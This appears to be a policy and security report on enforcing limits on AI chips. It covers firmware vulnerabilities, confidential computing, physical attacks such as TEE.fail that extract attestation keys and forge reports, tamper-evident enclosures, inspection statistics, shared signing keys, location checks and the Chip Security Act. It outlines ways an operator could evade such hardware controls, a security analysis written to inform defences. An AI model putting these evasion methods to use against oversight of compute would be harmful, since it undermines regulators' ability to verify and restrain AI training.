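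The same flaw can also disable machines. Eclypsium describes how an attacker could spread from one BMC across a management network and force thousands of servers into continuous reboots. A backup site may not help. Eclypsium warned in its 2023 research on earlier AMI flaws that a provider's fallback data centres in other regions could have the same flaws as the main one.

Central controllers create a similar risk even if each machine is secure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (August 2026) lists vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, which manages whole InfiniBand networks. The notice gives no details, but anyone who controls such a manager may be able to change the separation between tenants across a cluster. NVIDIA's advice to use one root password for the management controllers of all DPUs in a system creates the same risk.

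Signing keys are the most valuable target, because a thief can use them without finding a flaw. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to make Windows malware look like genuine NVIDIA software. Those certificates didn't sign GPU firmware, but a thief with a firmware key could remove a limit from every chip that accepts the key, or install firmware that stops the chips from working. A thief with a licensing key could issue unlimited licences.

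Buying from several suppliers helps if their products really are different. Thiergart and colleagues would encrypt connections between sites twice, with devices from two suppliers. If each device independently has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that both do is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But different brands may use the same code. The AMI flaw affected servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, so buying from all three would not have protected an operator against it.

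### Updates and separate keys

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release. A provider with 100,000 servers could update 1,000 of them first, another 10,000 a week later and the rest a week after that. If the new firmware stops servers from starting, the provider loses 1,000 servers instead of 100,000. But any flaw that the update was meant to fix remains on the last 89,000 servers for two more weeks. An attacker who gets malicious code into the update can also set that code to activate only after the last stage.

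In practice, fixes often take much longer than two weeks. NVIDIA's BlueField flaw CVE-2025-23256 became public on 4 September 2025, but Dell's advisory on it, *DSA-2026-119* (2026), first appeared on 26 February 2026, almost six months later. Dell's advisory for the October flaw took more than four months. Dell doesn't supply these updates for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3, so operators have to get them from NVIDIA. Those who followed NVIDIA's bulletins could have acted sooner.

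Rollback protection prevents an attacker from undoing a fix. An old version of the firmware still has a valid signature, so without this protection an attacker could reinstall it and use its known flaws. Petrie and Aarne describe devices that store a version number in secure memory and refuse to run firmware that is too old. But the protection may also prevent an operator from returning to the previous version if an update causes problems.

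Rollback protection doesn't make anyone install an update. A cloud company wants to fix flaws that its tenants could exploit, but an operator trying to escape a limit would rather keep them. Rohlf points out that patching is harder when the device is in an adversary's hands. A licensing authority could renew licences only for chips that attest to running current firmware. That would work against an operator who hasn't yet exploited the flaw, but after an exploit the chip might report a false version or no longer need a licence.

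If each chip has its own secret key, stealing one doesn't unlock the others. Petrie and Aarne would also have a guarantee processor accept an update only if enough designated parties approve it, with different approvers for different kinds of change. Requiring signatures from five of seven parties, for example, would mean a thief needs five keys, but it could also delay an urgent security fix.

A requirement for multiple approvals also has to cover changes to the firmware that checks the signatures. Otherwise, whoever can replace that firmware can remove the requirement. On current NVIDIA GPUs, a requirement for five approvals would still depend on NVIDIA's key.

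### Finding flaws with AI

AI systems can now help people search for flaws, but there is little public evidence about their effect on firmware. By late November 2026, stack.watch had counted 418 NVIDIA vulnerabilities published that year, compared with 174 in 2025 and 34 in 2024. AI may have contributed to the increase, but stack.watch doesn't identify a cause. NVIDIA has also released many new software products, which account for most of the recent entries. The site lists only one vulnerability under BlueField since 2018, fewer than NVIDIA has disclosed in the past 15 months, so its labels can't be used to identify a trend in firmware vulnerabilities.

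AI will probably help both attackers and defenders. NVIDIA's researchers had to reconstruct AMI's program from a firmware image, which is slow, skilled work that AI can speed up for anyone with a copy of the image. The maker also has the source code, so it can search for flaws more thoroughly and fix them before it ships a product. It can also use AI to test its fixes, which might have spared Supermicro some of its repeated repairs.

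Once a fix is public, AI helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can compare the old firmware with the new to find the flaw, then attack machines that still have it. AI can shorten that work to hours or days, but operators still have to wait for server makers to release the update and then schedule downtime. Until updates get faster, AI will probably make firmware attacks easier on balance, at least for products with as many old flaws as AMI's. Small checks should fare better because their makers have a realistic chance of finding every serious flaw before attackers do.

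An operator trying to evade a limit can keep a chip on its original firmware and use each new generation of AI models to search that firmware for flaws. A limit on a chip sold in 2026 therefore has to withstand the attack tools of 2030 if the chip is still useful then.

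## Attacks by an owner who has the hardware in hand

Unlike a cloud tenant, an operator who wants to escape a limit can take a server out of its rack, open it, replace parts and work on it undisturbed for months. Machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than others, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks. This protection doesn't help a regulator, because the operator employs the guards.

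Petrie and Aarne distinguish operators partly by whether they mind being caught. A company that secretly evades domestic rules can involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it, although Volkswagen involved dozens in its cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly breaks a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and if it helped design the hardware, it may have planted a weakness. A state that breaks the treaty openly could use thousands of experts and wouldn't have to hide the damage.

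The operator's goal determines how many devices it has to alter. One is enough to steal a model's weights, but escaping a limit on training may take hundreds or thousands. A defence that makes each device slow to open is therefore much more useful for enforcing training limits than for protecting weights.

### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing means running a job inside a TEE, so that the machine's owner can't read or change it. NVIDIA describes its version in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give more detail. It works roughly like this:

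1. The GPU starts up and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The GPU and the server's main processor each send an attestation report to a checking service. The GPU signs its report with a secret key built into the chip.
3. If both reports pass, the tenant sends the keys that decrypt its model and data.
4. The processor and the GPU then exchange only encrypted data. The encryption changes with every message, so an eavesdropper can't tell when the same data travels twice.

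The GPU also closes its debugging port and gives the BMC only anonymous readings about the card's health. It switches off its performance counters because they could reveal what a job is doing. Regulators who hope to detect training with such counters, as Rahman and Tajdari propose, may therefore not get some of the readings they need from a fully protected job.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this protection didn't yet cover jobs on several GPUs, but that was already out of date. Nertney and Mandakolathur had described modes for eight GPUs in August 2025, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises a version for a whole rack:

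| GPU generation | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs in one server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack | Inside the protected area |

The evidence for the rack-scale version comes mainly from NVIDIA's own announcements. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one common way of deploying protected jobs, lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but not Rubin. It also requires the operator to assign all the GPUs on a server to one virtual machine, so two tenants can't share a protected server. A training run on many racks would span many protected areas, and the developer would also have to secure the traffic between them.

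The protection reduces speed only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

NVIDIA also sells a "bare-metal" version to AI companies that want to run their models on someone else's machines without letting the owner read the models. It is one of the few commercial products meant to restrain an operator, but like any TEE, it doesn't limit what else the operator runs.

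The threat model is also narrower than a regulator would want. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks", such as devices that eavesdrop on the connections to the GPU or to main memory, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" without drawing a clear line between the two. They leave encryption of the server's main memory to the processor makers, Intel and AMD, whose own threat models exclude physical attacks on that memory. NVIDIA therefore depends on Intel and AMD to stop basic physical attacks on main memory, which neither company has promised to do.

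### Attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks that exploit this gap, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The data passing through it is encrypted, but current server processors encrypt memory in a predictable way:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can therefore still tell when the value at an address changes and when it returns to an earlier value. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer there, only two encrypted values appear, and the attacker may be able to work out which is which. With enough of these clues, an attacker can recover secret keys.

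WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it, making several addresses refer to the same physical location so the attacker can access protected data. The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the method to DDR5, which newer Intel and AMD servers use.

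The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail device uses off-the-shelf electronics costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for a thief who sneaks into a data centre, but not for the operator, who already controls the kernel.

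The most serious result for governance is that TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that Intel's system still classed as trusted. Anyone who has such a key can sign false reports. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about the attacks, the researchers forged a report with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also used stolen processor keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI jobs on NVIDIA GPUs without any TEE protection. This worked without breaking the GPU because the check relies partly on the processor's report.

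Suppose a regulator requires every server to attest that it runs only approved inference software. An operator who has copied a server's key could use that server for training while another computer signs the expected reports. The signatures would be valid, so the regulator couldn't detect the fraud by examining them.

Ansari argues that even states can't scale up physical attacks, because it is implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This is reasonable for attacks that need a semiconductor laboratory, but TEE.fail is much quicker. Schneier gives a time of three minutes and the forum post about 15. If an operator has 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, it has 1,250 servers to attack:

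1,250 × 15 minutes ≈ 310 hours

That is about eight weeks' work for one person, plus the time to open and reassemble the servers. Repeating the attack on a whole data centre is probably harder than demonstrating it in a laboratory, but an owner could still manage it even if the total were many times higher.

Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Neither company could easily repair the processors already in use, because the encryption circuit is part of the chip. The weakness is avoidable, though. According to *TEE Anchor*, an older Intel TEE for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, much as NVIDIA's does with every message to the GPU.

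It is unclear whether a similar attack would work on a Vera Rubin rack, which uses NVIDIA's own processors and a different type of memory. An attacker doesn't always need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root attestation secret from an older AMD server processor.

### Disturbing a signature check

An owner can also attack secure boot with voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the chip's power supply while the chip checks a firmware signature. The disturbance can cause the chip to accept firmware it should have rejected. This attack doesn't require the maker's signing key or a flaw in the firmware.

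Designers can make glitching harder by having the chip repeat important checks and compare the results, or by adding sensors for abnormal voltage. These defences take up space, and Ansari points out that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each security block seem barely enough once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attackers who measure power use. Designers could enlarge the blocks with a modest increase in chip area, but Petrie's figure of 0.5% is probably too low for a well-protected design.

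### Seals, sensors and fragile keys

An enclosure can protect a whole device. Petrie and Aarne compare three kinds, which differ in what happens after someone opens them.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows a visible trace if someone opens it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. It doesn't stop the owner from opening the device, so it works only if somebody inspects it later. Seals are cheap, and most data centres already have the cameras that would supplement them. Petrie and Aarne say that experts can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be hard to do so on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

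A tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds the device with a fine conductive mesh, and sensors detect the change in the mesh's electrical properties when someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect light, radiation or sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the device automatically erases its keys or permanently damages the accelerator. Erasing the keys is enough to protect secrets, but to prevent an owner from using the accelerator without its limits, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the owner can remove them.

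The third kind, called a physically unclonable function, derives a secret key from the enclosure's physical properties, such as tiny irregularities in the mesh. The device measures the mesh and recomputes the key each time it needs it, rather than storing it permanently. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh, so the key is lost and the device can no longer sign attestations. This works without a battery, but recomputing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. It is also a weak way to disable a chip, because if the key protects firmware that is the same on every chip, the owner needs only one leaked copy of the firmware to run them all.

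The US standard FIPS 140, which covers cryptographic devices, has four levels that roughly match this progression:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, and a device that erases its keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Sensors that detect a break-in from any direction, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

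Thiergart and colleagues require at least level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between an AI company's most secure sites. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. The cost per device is unknown, partly because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

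A level 4 certificate is also weak evidence that the same protection would work on a GPU. The certified devices are small and fairly cool, while accelerators need far more power and fast connections to each other.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and an enclosure has to let it escape without letting tools in. Designers could put a thin, heat-conducting barrier between the chip and its cooler. They could also enclose the cooler and pass air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

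A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. But breaking into it exposes more accelerators, and repairs become more frequent. Suppose 2% of accelerators need replacing each year. The chance that a sealed unit needs at least one replacement within a year is

eight GPUs: 1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 15%

72 GPUs: 1 − 0.98^72 ≈ 77%

If a technician opens the enclosure for every repair, an attacker can pretend to be doing repairs. The alternative is to include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place. A rack of 72 would lose about six in four years at this rate, so the spares would add roughly 8% to its accelerator costs. Leaving failed ones in place is easier in an NVL72 rack, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of AI chips, where traffic has to go around each failure.

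False alarms matter most if the enclosure destroys the chip. If each of 100,000 enclosures gives a false alarm once in a thousand years on average, the operator loses about 100 chips a year. That would be tolerable, since Meta's run on 16,000 GPUs had more than eight interruptions a day. The greater worry is that a cooling failure or an earthquake could set off thousands at once. A saboteur might also trigger them deliberately, so states may be reluctant to accept hardware that can destroy itself.

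### What 60 inspections can find

With tamper-evident enclosures, inspectors don't have to check every device. Suppose an operator has 10,000 devices and has altered 5% of them. Each randomly chosen device has a 95% chance of being intact, so the chance that 60 inspections find at least one altered device is about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Inspectors have to look at many more devices if the operator has altered fewer. The last column below assumes that the altered devices are Vera Rubin GPUs training together at 40% of peak 8-bit speed:

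| Altered devices out of 10,000 | Chance that 60 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance | Time for the altered devices to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | About 60 | 33 days |
| 100 | 45% | About 295 | 5½ months |
| 10 | 6% | About 2,590 | 4½ years |

Inspecting a sample of devices works well against large violations, and the smallest violations matter little for a limit on training. Mid-sized violations are the difficult case. An owner can train a substantial model on 100 current GPUs and has a better than even chance of escaping detection in a single round of 60 inspections. Repeating the round every three months would raise the chance of detection within a year to about 91%, but the training run would have finished by then. Interrupting such a run on 500 GPUs would also require inspections more than once a month. Inspections offer almost no protection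 against the theft of weights, which takes only one device.

The calculation assumes that inspecting an altered device always reveals the tampering. If it does so only half the time, the 95% falls to

1 − 0.975^60 ≈ 78%

The chance that an inspection detects a TEE.fail attack could fall close to zero, because the operator can remove the interposer after copying the key, and an ordinary server has no seal to show that anyone opened it. The inspectors also need a complete list of devices, a random sample that the operator can't influence, and access before the operator can swap altered devices for intact ones. Petrie and Aarne note that a company might report its altered chips as lost. That would work for a few chips, but 500 missing chips would be suspicious.

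### How tamper-proof the hardware has to be

Some people argue that hardware limits are worthless against a state unless the hardware is tamper-proof. A state has the laboratories and time to defeat any enclosure, and attackers can practise on as many devices as they own. No known hardware would meet this standard.

Ansari argues for a lower standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Under this standard, breaking the hardware should cost companies and criminal groups more than following the rules, and a state that breaks it should leave evidence for inspectors to find. Petrie and Aarne similarly want evasion to do most operators more harm than good. But one of their examples, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor one because it has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

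Tamper evidence seems sufficient when the operator has something to lose if caught and the other side can respond in time. This is usually true of a company under domestic law, which faces fines and prosecution, and may also be true of a state that benefits from a treaty and wants to stay in it. Seals on servers would be a sensible first step in both cases, because they are cheap and would make attacks like TEE.fail harder to hide.

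Checking enclosures for signs of tampering isn't sufficient against a state that has decided to break the rules openly, because it can refuse to admit the inspectors. Against such a state, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator when someone tampers with it, though it doesn't have to succeed every time. Suppose 50 teams each attack one device a day, and half of the attempts destroy the chip. Unlocking 500 chips would take 20 days and destroy another 500. If the unlocked chips were Vera Rubin GPUs, a training run of 10^25 operations would take 33 more days. Other states would have 53 days to react, compared with 33 if the chips had no enclosures. This gain is modest, and it would shrink if the teams found a faster method.

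Seals and self-disabling enclosures don't help against a weakness planted during design or manufacture, because every device would have the same hidden flaw and all the seals would be intact. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting each device with three such processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree. An attacker would then have to compromise two manufacturers to lift a limit or to shut down working chips.

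## Who sets the rules, and how far they have been adopted

Even a chip that nobody can open applies whatever rules its keyholder signs. For example, a circuit that stops the chip when its signed licence runs out can serve different purposes depending on who holds the signing key. A cloud company can use it to disable a stolen server, NVIDIA can use it to rent out the chip's full speed by the hour, and the US government can use the same circuit to shut down a data centre in Malaysia.

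### Who could hold the keys

| Keyholder | Whom it can bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its jobs and tenants | It can lift any rule that restricts itself |
| Chip maker | Every operator that buys its chips | Its home government can put pressure on it |
| One government | Operators at home and abroad | Other states have little reason to trust it |
| Several parties who must all sign | All operators, including those in the signatory states | Any one party can block a change |

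Most products on the market leave the operator in charge. NVIDIA also has some power over operators, because it signs the firmware that its GPUs run. It can change what the GPUs do through an update, but only on machines whose owners install it. Political pressure at home can also lead a chip maker to impose new conditions on foreign buyers. On 30 November 2026, while Congress was considering new export laws, NVIDIA announced closer oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology.

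Shared control would work like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In one version Ansari describes, a large training run could start only after every party had signed it. In another, a chip's operating licence would need approval from all or most governments in a group. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Open questions include who would manage the keys, what would happen if a signatory didn't respond, and how long approval would delay a job.

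Choosing the signatories may be harder than any of these. According to research that Ansari cites, countries with little or no computing infrastructure have little chance of using compute governance to influence AI. These countries could be subject to rules that others sign.

### How the rules would change

Rival states can't agree on one set of rules and leave it in the chips forever, because better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less useful. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, therefore consider agreements in which guarantee processors enforce rules that the parties can update. An update could work like this:

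1. The parties draft new rules and publish the code.
2. Each designated approver reviews the code and signs it.
3. The owner loads the update, and the guarantee processor checks the signatures.
4. The processor applies the new rules until they expire.
5. If the approvers haven't agreed on a replacement by then, the processor falls back on a baseline set of rules.

Because the code is public, every state can read the rules its own chips apply. A processor that accepts only published, jointly signed rules also gives no state a secret way to switch off another's chips. Under discretionary enforcement, by contrast, an authority decides case by case whose chips may keep running. Aarne and Petrie treat such enforcement as a possible supplement to these rules.

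Expiry keeps every device on current rules, but it also lets any approver gain power by withholding its signature. How much power depends on the baseline that applies once the rules expire. If the baseline stops the chips, one approver can shut down everybody's, including its own. If it removes all limits, an approver that wants to train without limits can refuse to sign and wait for the rules to expire. Aarne and Petrie describe the baseline as a "bill of rights" as well as a fallback, which suggests a middle course where ordinary work could continue under the baseline, but training runs above, for example, 10^26 operations would need a current approval.

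Other options are to keep existing rules in force longer during a disagreement, and to replace unanimous consent with a supermajority. If an update needs five of seven signatures, any three parties can block it, and any five can impose it on the other two. A state that expects to be outvoted will probably insist on unanimity.

### Agreeing on a design

Even if the rules are public, the hardware that enforces them could contain a backdoor. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and a hidden weakness in a tamper-resistant enclosure could be harder to find than one in cryptography. Aarne and Petrie propose three ways for rival states to get a design they can all accept.

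The fastest approach is to review an existing design. This suits software and the logic of the guarantee processor, since reviewers can check much of it after the design is finished. Open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer a starting point. Commercial designs are less suitable because their makers designed them against weaker attackers and hurried to ship them.

States could also design the components together from the start and justify every choice to each other. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need to be designed this way, because physical security is a less established science.

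If the states can't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor then couldn't lift a limit, but it could still lock the device by producing a false output. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to raise costs, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip, which they consider tolerable.

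Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to choose a design the other couldn't defeat. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

### Leverage and sabotage

China objected to remote control of chips before any law required such control. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. In August NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have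 them, because attackers could exploit them.

Reber's argument is strong against a secret command that can stop every chip, but weaker against an expiring licence, because it has no "off" command for an attacker to steal. An attacker could still stop the chips by keeping the licensing authority offline until the licences ran out, so the authority would need several independent sites.

A hostile government's misuse of remote shutdown is harder to guard against than a hacker's. Ansari points out that the power to disable chips remotely would sit with a few chip-producing states, currently dominated by the United States, and that importing states will resist this. Nuclear inspections are a poor precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

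Multi-party signing is the best reply to this objection, but only for states that are among the signers. A country that imports all its chips and isn't a signer would be as vulnerable to a group of governments as to a single one.

### Trust and surveillance

Controls can also drive buyers to other suppliers. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which export controls that are too strict speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry, while lax ones let buyers get around them. The rival's chipmakers also have a good sales argument if a foreign government can switch off the chips they compete with.

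Some buyers may accept restrictions if they get something in return. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a server company that sells in Malaysia. The executive worries about another layer of compliance for honest customers, but says his company will adopt NVIDIA's monitoring tool if it helps to get approval. His company sells machines for commercial use, so his view is weak evidence of what a foreign defence ministry would accept.

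Surveillance is another concern. According to Ansari, the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim and two colleagues support governing AI through compute but warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control of compute could entrench existing inequalities of power. Sastry and colleagues similarly warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry.

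Designers can limit what a check reveals. A chip can report that it is in an approved country without disclosing what jobs it is running, and a guarantee processor can confirm one fact about a training run without revealing the model. But Ansari sees a basic tension between privacy and verification, because more privacy generally means weaker evidence for the inspector. This is a serious problem for workload checks but a smaller one for location checks, which need no access to the job.

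### How to locate a chip

The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the round-trip time t gives a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply takes two milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 km away:

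300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km

A chip in southern China, about 2,000 km away, would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because congestion can delay replies from nearby chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Ansari, chips such as the H100 already have suitable security hardware. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. An owner who has extracted a chip's key can defeat the check by having another computer, for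 example in Singapore, answer in the chip's place.

NVIDIA now plans to require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. It has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Martin reports that the tool can verify a GPU's location and identity and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

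### Location is not workload

Checking a chip's location does not limit what it computes. A data centre in Malaysia whose 10,000 H100s all pass a daily location check could still use them to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about a month. The check would give the same result whether the run was for the owner or for a Chinese company renting the chips over the internet.

In November 2026, the US export-control bureau issued rules intended to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by remotely renting chips in third-country data centres. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

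A location check can help enforce a limit if something acts on the result. Ansari describes "region locking", in which a chip disables itself when it can't prove where it is. This would control where the chip runs, but a chip in an approved place could still run any job.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on this subject has moved further from workload limits since its introduction in May 2025. The original text required location verification for exported AI chips. It also ordered a study of "workload verification methods" and of ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have made the Commerce Department require location verification within a year.

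Supporters of the bill argue that export controls need it because inspectors cannot keep up with smuggling. One supporter, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), cites press reports that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months. It also cites a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), NVIDIA staff told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's later announcement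 about Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank. In June, Representative Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the House defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), no longer requires either of the two studies. It still requires a study of ways to prevent tampering and of any other method against unauthorised use that the Commerce Secretary thinks appropriate. The Secretary could therefore still study workload verification, but wouldn't have to.

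The June text would work in stages:

- Within 210 days of enactment, Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms.
- Within 270 days, it proposes regulations.
- Within a year, it requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination.
- After two years, and then annually for three more, it assesses whether the mechanisms need improvement.

The mechanism could be outside the chip. On-site audits would count, as would statements from a trusted American company that it still controls all its chips, and location checks through a trusted server. If a check fails, the rules may require someone to inform Commerce. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and recommend looser export rules for countries where chips have the mechanism.

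The text also states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nor does it direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This answers much of the kill-switch objection, but not all of it, because the clause limits only how people may read this law, and the text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

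None of the requirements apply to chips in the United States, so they would not limit what an American AI company could train there. For chips abroad, the company would only have to show that they had not gone to a forbidden destination.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act has not become law. Its supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the Senate's version was set to include it and two other measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act restricts chip sales, and the MATCH Act restricts chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The House passed its own defence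 bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach all three measures to the final bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes this as the last approval congressional leaders needed. By 4 December they had not released the final text, so the wording could still differ from Huizenga's June version.

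According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act in the package would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. As described, none of the three measures would build a limit on computation into a chip.

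### Ansari's ratings, updated

In April 2026 Ansari rated seven kinds of enforcement on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept.

| Enforcement mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
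|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse or suspend customers | Currently deployable | Unchanged |
| Limits on links between chips, set outside the chips | Near-term | Already deployable against tenants |
| Limits on links, built into the chips | Speculative | Unchanged |
| Off-switches inside chips | Requires R&D | Unchanged |
| Remote disabling or slowing | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Signed throttling designed and simulated, not built |
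| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | Congress close to tightening them |
| Compute thresholds and reporting | Currently deployable | Unchanged |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Small prototype for single jobs |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Currently deployable; near-term for full control of production | Congress close to tightening them |

The rating for external limits on links is too low for a cloud company that wants to restrain a tenant, since NVLink partitions and network cards already impose such limits. It is about right for a regulator that wants to restrain an operator.

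WADJET, El-Hadedy's gate for approving individual jobs, is a working prototype of hardware licensing, so the rating "requires R&D" no longer applies to licensing by operators that want to restrict their own jobs. It still applies to licensing by governments that want to restrict chip owners, because an owner can bypass WADJET by resetting the chip.

Software-based location tracking, which Ansari rated as near-term, is already in wide use through Fleet Intelligence. Tracking that works even when the chip's owner tampers with it still requires R&D.

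Every enforcement mechanism that Ansari rated currently deployable works through law, trade or contracts. A customer can lose an account or fail to get an export licence, but no deployed mechanism in the table lets an outside authority control what an owner's chips compute.

### How long replacement takes

A mechanism built into new chips does not affect chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take a total of 5½ to 8 years, including four for wide deployment. Deployment time depends mostly on how fast the world adds computing power, because new chips can outnumber old ones long before the old ones wear out.

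Suppose that installed compute doubles every nine months, that every new chip carries the mechanism and that nobody retires an old one. Three years contain four doublings, so the old chips' share of the total falls to

(1/2)^4 = 1/16 ≈ 6%

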